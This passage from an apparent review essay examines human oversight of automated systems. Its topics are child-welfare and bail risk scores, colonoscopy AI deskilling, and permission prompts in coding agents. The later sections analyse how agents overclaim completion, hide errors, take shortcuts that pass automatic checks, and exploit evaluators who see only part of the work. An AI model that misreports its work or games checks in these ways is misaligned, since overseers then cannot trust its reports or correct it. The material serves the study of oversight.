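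Green finds a weakness in each approach. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every output without examining it. Freedom to disagree helps only if people can tell when the software is wrong, and Green cites studies in which they discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. As for meaningful oversight, officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the software, explanations have not made people better at using its predictions, and automation bias persists after training.

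Green also argues that these policies protect institutions more than the public. A promise of human review can make a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt, and the agency can then blame an employee for the harm it causes. Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that his department's facial recognition system is wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy investigators after a wrong match led police to arrest an innocent man.

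Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments, including Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. People who follow wrong advice on an unfamiliar task may do better in their own jobs, where they know the work and have other sources of information.

### A miscalculated score in child welfare

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied officials who corrected a faulty score. The officials worked on a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decided which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated by a statistical model from public records about the family. The score estimated how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the estimated risk of removal reached 18, the screen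 marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without one.

The county later discovered that a software fault had given the model wrong inputs. Some database queries had returned zero, so the calculation could leave out parts of a family's history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory mark.

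Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have been marked as mandatory, whatever score the screen showed.

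Outcomes after the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes exist only for calls that led to an investigation, so they can't show how often workers wrongly closed a call.

The errors also affected only families with a history, because a query that wrongly returns zero does not change the score of a family without one. A worker who opens an affected family's records will probably notice that history. The corrected score is estimated from the same records, so a worker who read them and ignored the displayed score would tend to agree with the corrected score without realising that the displayed one was wrong.

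Workers did pay some attention to the tool. Among calls that belonged in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, though the need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of the increase. The study is therefore good evidence that workers continued to form their own view of each case, but weaker evidence that they recognised errors in the score.

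### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies found that these scores either did not reduce the number of people in jail or reduced it much less than supporters had expected, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often overrode recommendations to release a defendant.

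A 2019 study by Alex Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after judges began to receive risk scores for bail decisions. Albright found two reasons: judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

Differences between counties in how often judges follow the tool's advice could widen the racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two counties. In the first, 80 are white and 20 are Black, and judges follow the advice 90% of the time for both groups. In the second, 20 are white and 80 are Black, and judges follow it 60% of the time for both groups. Overall, judges release 84 of the 100 white defendants and 66 of the 100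 Black defendants. Asking each judge to treat defendants equally would not close this gap, because each judge already does.

Two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that a judge can see but the score leaves out, so a difference in overrides does not by itself prove bias. It is also hard to show that an override was a mistake. The court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so when a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done.

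A study of sentencing in Maryland is closer to the child-welfare case because it involved recommendations known to be wrong, in this case sentences that people had miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The hotline workers also corrected errors unevenly. They caught scores that were too low across a wide range, but clearly resisted inflated scores only at the top of the scale. Overseers who reliably catch errors in one direction may therefore miss errors in the other.

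Courts have treated a judge's discretion as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

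### When overrides help

The hotline workers could consult the call and the family's records, which the fault had not affected. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret what they found. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. A police officer who compares a photograph with a facial recognition match, or a reader who has only an agent's report, has much less independent evidence.

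Whether a person can correct the software also depends on the type of error. When the inputs are wrong, someone who has the right ones can fix the mistake. But even with perfect inputs, a model will sometimes be wrong about whether a defendant will return to court, because nobody can know this in advance. A judge with the same information has no obvious way to identify those cases, and one who overrides the score on instinct may be wrong more often than the model.

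Green's conclusion and the child-welfare results also address different questions, so both can be right. Green asks whether overrides improve decisions overall, while De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people override wrong scores more often than others. Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory marks and 43% of the mistaken ones. If a hypothetical 10% of marks had been mistaken, 1,000 marks would have led to 340 overrides, 43 of which would have corrected a mistaken mark. The other 297 would not necessarily have been wrong, because the score is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. But if most of them were wrong, the overrides could have done more harm than good even though workers were better than chance at spotting errors.

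For the same reason, the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. Some of the guidance that Green reviewed treats a decision as fully automated if the official agrees with the software too often, but an official can pass that test by disagreeing at random.

The workers saw only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs could have exposed the fault, or could have led workers to trust the displayed summary and stop opening the original records. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they would have less practice deciding without it.

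### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who work with AI might also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

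In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

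| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI was introduced, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without using it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. When doctors used the AI, the share was also lower than before its introduction, but that difference could be due to chance.

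The main objection is that the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen whether the AI was on or off, and it did fall in both cases. The researchers could not adjust fully for such differences because they did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison were examined.

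Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Detection fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, which could be partly due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

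The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found an average of about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before they began using the AI and in eight patients examined without it afterwards.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for the change. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI during colonoscopy. If the doctors had only got into the habit of looking less carefully, they might recover soon after the AI was removed, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

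If working with AI makes doctors less careful without it, some trials may have overstated its benefits. In the second period at the Polish clinics, detection was 2.9 points higher with the AI on than with it off. In a trial that began after the AI arrived, this difference would count as a benefit, even though detection had been even higher before anyone used the system. Zhou thinks it is too early to explain earlier trials this way without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had already used AI.

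### After doctors stop using the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 doctors in Norway across 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

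| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more while they used the AI. Neither group performed significantly differently after using it than before, so the researchers found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

This result and the Polish one could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the AI. But a hospital that uses AI most of the time would still have a problem on the day the system failed.

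The Norwegian study also does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the plausible results include a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning and reached the last phase about two years after they started, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Several of them performed few examinations in that phase. The study also counted polyps by estimated size, which is less reliable than confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

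Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though they think ordinary learning could also have affected this result. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

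None of these results settles whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. A stronger study would introduce AI at some randomly chosen clinics and compare unassisted examinations there with those at the other clinics in the same months. A change in the national screening programme would then affect both groups.

### Warnings that change the medical record

If a hospital checks its AI's accuracy by comparing past warnings with what happened to the patients, a warning that led to successful treatment will look like a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the infection alert.

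Suppose a model warns doctors about patients who are likely to develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without early treatment, 60 of those 100 would develop the injury, as would 40 of the other 900. The doctors treat all 100 flagged patients early, which prevents 40 of the 60 injuries.

| | If nobody acted on the warnings | In the hospital's records |
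|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop the injury | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop the injury | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 20% |
| Share of injuries that the model predicted | 60% | 33% |

Someone who read only the records would conclude that four warnings in five were false and might switch the model off, although it had helped to prevent 40 injuries. But the records don't prove that the model is good either, because they would look the same if only 20 of the flagged patients had been at risk and the treatment had done nothing. A supplier could therefore defend a poor model by claiming that its false alarms were injuries the doctors had prevented.

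A new model trained on these records can also underestimate patients' risk. Suppose the hospital trains one and sets it to flag patients whose risk is above 30%. Patients like the 100 in the first group now appear to have a risk of 20%, so the new model does not flag them. Doctors no longer give them early treatment, and 60 in every 100 develop the injury. A third model trained on those results would flag them again, so successive models would alternate between flagging and not flagging these patients, like the models in Perdomo and colleagues' example.

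Recording who received treatment helps, but not if doctors treated every flagged patient, because that leaves no similar untreated patients to compare them with. The hospital could run the model for some months without showing its warnings and see how many come true. It could also withhold a random sample of warnings later, but that would be hard to justify if the treatment is known to work.

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a poor outcome for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative care instead of treatment meant to cure them. If 30 of 100 such patients would have survived with treatment, but all 100 receive palliative care and die, the model's 30 mistakes will look like correct predictions in the records. A model trained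 on those records will learn to make the same prediction with more confidence.

Field evidence is less direct. Challen and colleagues cite a study in which models that predicted kidney injury produced more false positives over time as the injury became less common. They attribute this to changing patterns of disease, not to doctors acting on the warnings. But effective warnings would also make the injury rarer and increase the number of apparent false alarms. A hospital that saw this pattern would need to know how its doctors had responded to the warnings to determine the cause.

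The child-welfare score could alter its own records in the opposite direction. It predicts, among other outcomes, whether a child will be removed from home after an investigation. Once workers saw the scores, high-risk families became more likely to be investigated. Some later removals may therefore have happened partly because of the score, and a model trained on them would count them as evidence that such families are dangerous. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test for this effect.

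### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

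These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Teaching students about automation bias in Skitka's experiment reduced only one of the two kinds of error, so awareness is a modest safeguard. The records that hotline workers could check against the score were more useful. Green would require an agency to show that its overseers can catch errors, and to win public approval, before it adopts a system.

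Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. To apply their standard, an agency would have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the overseer. The hospital in the kidney example could not do this from its ordinary records, because they don't show which flagged patients would have become ill without treatment.

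## Usage records, fieldwork and surveys of people supervising agents

Someone supervising a coding agent may have to judge dozens of commands in an afternoon, whereas a hotline worker sees one score for each call. Companies that sell agents can record every approval and interruption, for far more people than a researcher could watch. These records show what a supervisor clicked, but not what she read or understood. Interviews and fieldwork provide more evidence of what supervisors read and understood, but only for a few people.

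### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. At the start of 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. The rate rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A *turn* is the work the agent does after one message from the user.)

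The rise in automatic approval could mean that people oversee the agent less as they get used to it. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which each success without incident makes it seem safer to check less. Anthropic suggests instead that, as users gain experience, they move from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the extra interruptions are a sign that experienced users are still watching.

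Neither reading covers everything that could have changed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may have taken a while to change a default they never wanted. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

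Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, users had supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of them. In another 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without examining the work.

If refusing a permission prompt doesn't count as an interruption, people could interrupt the agent more often while stopping it less often overall. If a new user sees four permission prompts in each turn and refuses 3% of them, about 11% of turns contain a refusal. If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she stops the agent in about 16% of turns. An experienced user who approves everything automatically has no prompts to refuse, so if she interrupts 9% of turns, she stops the agent in only 9%. The four prompts are invented, but the example shows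 why the interruption rate is hard to interpret without the refusals.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may give the least supervision to the work that is hardest to check.

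### Evidence that could separate the two readings

To tell whether automatic approval reduces oversight or changes its form, researchers would need to know what users do with the attention it frees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several suitable measures, including whether people spend longer reviewing complex work than simple work, whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, and how many planted errors they catch.

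A study could follow the same users before and after they switched to automatic approval. If they began to open more changed files and run more tests, and caught as many planted errors as before, they would have changed their method of oversight without weakening it. If they caught fewer, their oversight would have weakened, however often they interrupted the agent. Randomly assigning the default setting to new users would help separate its effect from the preferences of people who choose it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse it to judge performance.

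In logs from outside Anthropic, interruptions make up only a small part of people's supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection from which Yang and colleagues drew their sample of reports. In its almost 18,000 sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% could therefore be small compared with changes in what users say after the agent has finished.

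Baumann and colleagues also found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code that went into the project, compared with 55.9% where developers wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers note that the agent's code may have been better in the first group, or that developers may have examined it less. An automated scanner found about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line in that group, which makes better code a less likely explanation. However, the sessions may have involved different kinds of software, and the scanner did not measure how carefully anyone read the code.

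Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) lends some support to the more favourable reading, because people who understood the task delegated more and still got better results. In about 400,000 sessions, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise met the strictest test of success 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

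But Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so some people may have counted as experts because they supervised closely. To count as a success, a session needed evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The empty backup could have counted, because the engineer was satisfied and the script ran without an error.

### Permission prompts and plans

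People reject an agent's plan for a task far more often than its request to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

People could have approved 97% of commands without being careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 in 100 were safe and useful. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command, which can be obscure and interrupts whatever else the user is doing. The user can compare a plan with what she wanted, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a better version before any work begins.

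The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If people exempt routine commands first, the remaining prompts deserve more attention than the average command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous prompt. The testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

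That last figure is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users do, the danger hardly affected their response by that stage. The decline also resembles the loss of attention in monitoring experiments, except that these testers had to click on every prompt, which evidently did not ensure that they read the prompts.

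The decline could also have happened without any change in attention, because people who click without reading may get through more prompts and so make up more of the later group. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with code that was not their own. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Developers whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human approval works badly, because it published the result to support replacing prompts by default with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.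 The experiment is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail as a safeguard, but not that developers approve 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

Some harmful actions got past users in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that a model graded as seriously harmful, comparable to deleting records from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

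### What developers say they check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Few watched an agent as it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers divided their projects into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

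The people supervising agents put more effort into the work before and after the agent ran. Some listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent, argued with it over the design or wrote the central part of the code themselves, partly so they would have less to review and repair later. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans.

When reviewing finished work, developers also tended to assume that the agent had followed its plan, and they treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both habits are risky, given Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's findings on reports that resemble the plan and the number of defects that passed the automatic checks unnoticed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

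How closely developers reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. These differences are reasonable, provided that nobody later puts the prototype into service without a proper review.

When developers asked an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Checking a fix carefully can therefore take as much work as the first review, which gives a busy developer a strong reason to check only whether the original problem is gone. The interviews do not show how often developers did only that.

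### An answer that was right by accident

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research organisation Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks properly. The field notes, from October to December 2025, record how the team decided what to tell the agent before an analysis, looked for signs of trouble during it and audited the finished work.

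In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the automatic check accepted. If five flies moved at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres a second, for example, the average would be 10, and an agent that used only one fly would get the right answer only if it picked the third. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had done the calculation.

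Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Reading them all might have taken a person longer than finding the answer.

The lead researcher on the project had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rose and fell together, he could spot the error before the agent went any further. The check could miss one common mistake, though. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot would still look plausible, and the program would run without an error.

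Passi and Singh use this plot to illustrate live monitoring, although the team did not watch the agents continuously. The plot better supports the narrower point that an expert can choose a simple picture that quickly exposes certain errors. An overseer who does not know how flies walk could learn nothing from the same picture.

The team also argued about how much of the method to specify in the instructions. Brief instructions left the agent to make more decisions, some of them wrong. Detailed ones could supply so much of the solution that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. Ordinary users have a similar problem, since writing instructions that rule out every mistake may take as long as doing the work.

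All of this evidence comes from one laboratory, where people examined agents as part of their job. That gave them much more reason to investigate an answer that had already passed than a biologist who only wanted the average speed would have had.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents, as companies now design and deploy them, weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce more material than people can examine, and they ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. As users hand over more of the work, they get less practice at it and become less able to judge the rare failures that most require a competent supervisor. This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants to people who use an agent and supervise it at the same time.

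The paper also describes a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent using approval as a sign of good work, a tired user's quick approvals can reinforce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would encourage the next user to approve even faster. This could happen without the company intending it.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The results from Anthropic's testers fit the claim about repeated approval, although it is uncertain why refusals declined. The claim about lost skills relies mainly on studies of other kinds of work, such as one of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The colonoscopy studies show that such a loss is hard to establish even among doctors whose results researchers can count. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

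One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a long and changing plan. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Both points are reasons why adapting would be difficult, but neither shows that people fail to do it. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve less and interrupt more, might have adapted successfully.

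Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person may not read an explanation either. They recommend asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, letting users review a completed piece of work as a whole, rotating people between tasks, and having them practise regularly without AI. These proposals come from research on other systems, and the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

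Anthropic likewise opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says that overseers should be able to intervene when it matters. Passi and Singh would add that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They therefore disagree mainly about whether users who stop approving each step can still see enough to know when to step in. Passi co-wrote the interview study, the position paper and the laboratory report, so their agreement on this point does not amount to three independent findings.

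### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

Developers' answers about how often they verify an agent's work are hard to interpret. Someone who clicked through 50 prompts without reading them could truthfully say that she had approved every command. The agent's records can also mislead, because someone who reads all the changes in a separate program might appear to have checked nothing.

Many of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they sometimes skipped reading an agent's reasoning. That does not show how much they skipped, whether they checked the code another way, or what they missed.

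Findings from surveys and logs can also seem to conflict because the two methods measure different things. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite field observations and a survey by Huang and others, which suggest that experienced developers rarely let an agent write a program unsupervised and prefer to steer and edit its work. Yet in 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Both could be true, even of the same people, because a developer can direct an agent closely without typing any code. In over a third of those sessions, the user repeatedly corrected the agent in detail.

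The most serious difficulty is that people can't report an error they never noticed. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident about most of the code in which they had missed a defect, so they would probably have said in a survey that they had checked it properly. Self-reports also depend on memory, and the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed recalled far fewer failures unprompted than they recognised from examples.

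Professional standards may also influence the answers, since few developers want to admit releasing code they have not read. Twelve of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for the same company as the interviewers. That may have made some more open, because they could discuss confidential work, and others more cautious.

Interviews remain the best of these sources for learning people's reasons, such as why a developer trusts a plan or dreads another full review. Surveys of how often people check would be more convincing if researchers asked about one recent task and compared the answers with the usage records. A developer could list the files she opened and the tests she ran before accepting the agent's last fix, and the researchers could then see whether any of those checks would have exposed a fault.

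## Experiments in which reports influence automated judges and training

When a user approves an agent's report without reading it, the approval usually affects only one task. But if a developer later trains the agent on such approvals, the training can influence every report the agent writes from then on. Mitchell and colleagues raised this possibility without measuring it, and other researchers have analysed and tested parts of the process.

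### When overclaiming earns more than honesty

In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training needs so many scores that developers often use an automated judge. If the judge bases part of the reward on the model's own report, it will tend to give a higher reward when the model says it finished the task. Training then makes the model more likely to say so, even when it did not finish. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model may describe similar work differently across attempts, and training favours the descriptions that the judge rewards.

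Suppose an agent has done part of a task. An honest report of the partial work earns 0.4. A false report that the whole task is finished earns 0.9 if nobody checks it and 0 if a check exposes it. If checks expose a share p of these overclaims, overclaiming earns 0.9(1 − p) on average, which is more than honesty earns as long as p is below about 56%. If an exposed overclaim earns −1 instead of 0, the average falls to 0.9(1 − p) − p, and overclaiming earns more than honesty only while p is below about 26%.

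These thresholds assume that a check always exposes an overclaim. If a check exposes an overclaim only half the time and there is no penalty, overclaiming is the better strategy even when the developer checks every report. With the penalty, the developer would have to check about 53% of reports to make honesty the better strategy.

The developer could also raise the reward for honest reports of partial work. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.4, overclaiming would no longer bring a higher reward once checks exposed 22% of overclaims, even with no penalty for those caught. But the reward for finishing the task would then be only 0.2 higher than the reward for admitting that part of it is missing, so the agent would have less reason to finish.

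An overseer who checks only when it is worth the effort for the current task may therefore check too little for training, because this ignores what the agent learns from unchecked rewards. The incentive to overclaim is also greatest on tasks the agent cannot finish, since it can earn 0.9 honestly on tasks it can finish. This fits the report in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks.

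### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who score an agent's work rarely see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The paper models an evaluator who sees only some of what happened, such as a log, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better under that belief. Training on these choices maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator, which can differ from how good it is.

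Lang and colleagues define two ways the trained agent can go wrong, each compared with an agent that does the work as well as possible. In *deceptive inflation*, evaluators overestimate the agent's work more, and the work looks better to them. In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate the agent's work less, but the agent achieves this by doing worse work. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor learns more about the work, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

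Their main theorem applies when a given attempt always produces the same observations. In that case, if training selects an agent that looks best but isn't, that agent must show at least one of the two failures. The selected agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if the overestimate is higher, the underestimate is lower, or both.

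One of the paper's examples resembles the backup case. An agent has to install a piece of software and can suppress any error message. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. To use invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time, and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −10, a hidden failure −12 and no attempt 0. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 2, while one that hides them averages 1.2. But an evaluator who thinks that one in five logs that don't mention the software conceals a failure would value such logs at −2.4, so the agent that hides errors would appear to average about 5.

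Hiding errors keeps its advantage unless the evaluator believes that at least five in six silent logs conceal a failure. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not make the mistake of rewarding silence, because an agent that always attempts the installation and hides its errors leaves a silent log only when it fails. The mistaken evaluator, like the trusting overseer in the earlier Bayes example, misjudges how often a reassuring signal accompanies bad work.

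Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too quick to assume that no message means the agent skipped the task, training teaches the agent to produce the log every time.

The researchers also tried correcting for what the evaluator could not see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The correction also requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see a given log, which a developer could only estimate.

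Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does. Their model therefore excludes a case that matters a great deal for work reports, in which the agent simply tells the evaluator that it succeeded. They mention this possibility, with the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but leave it for later work.

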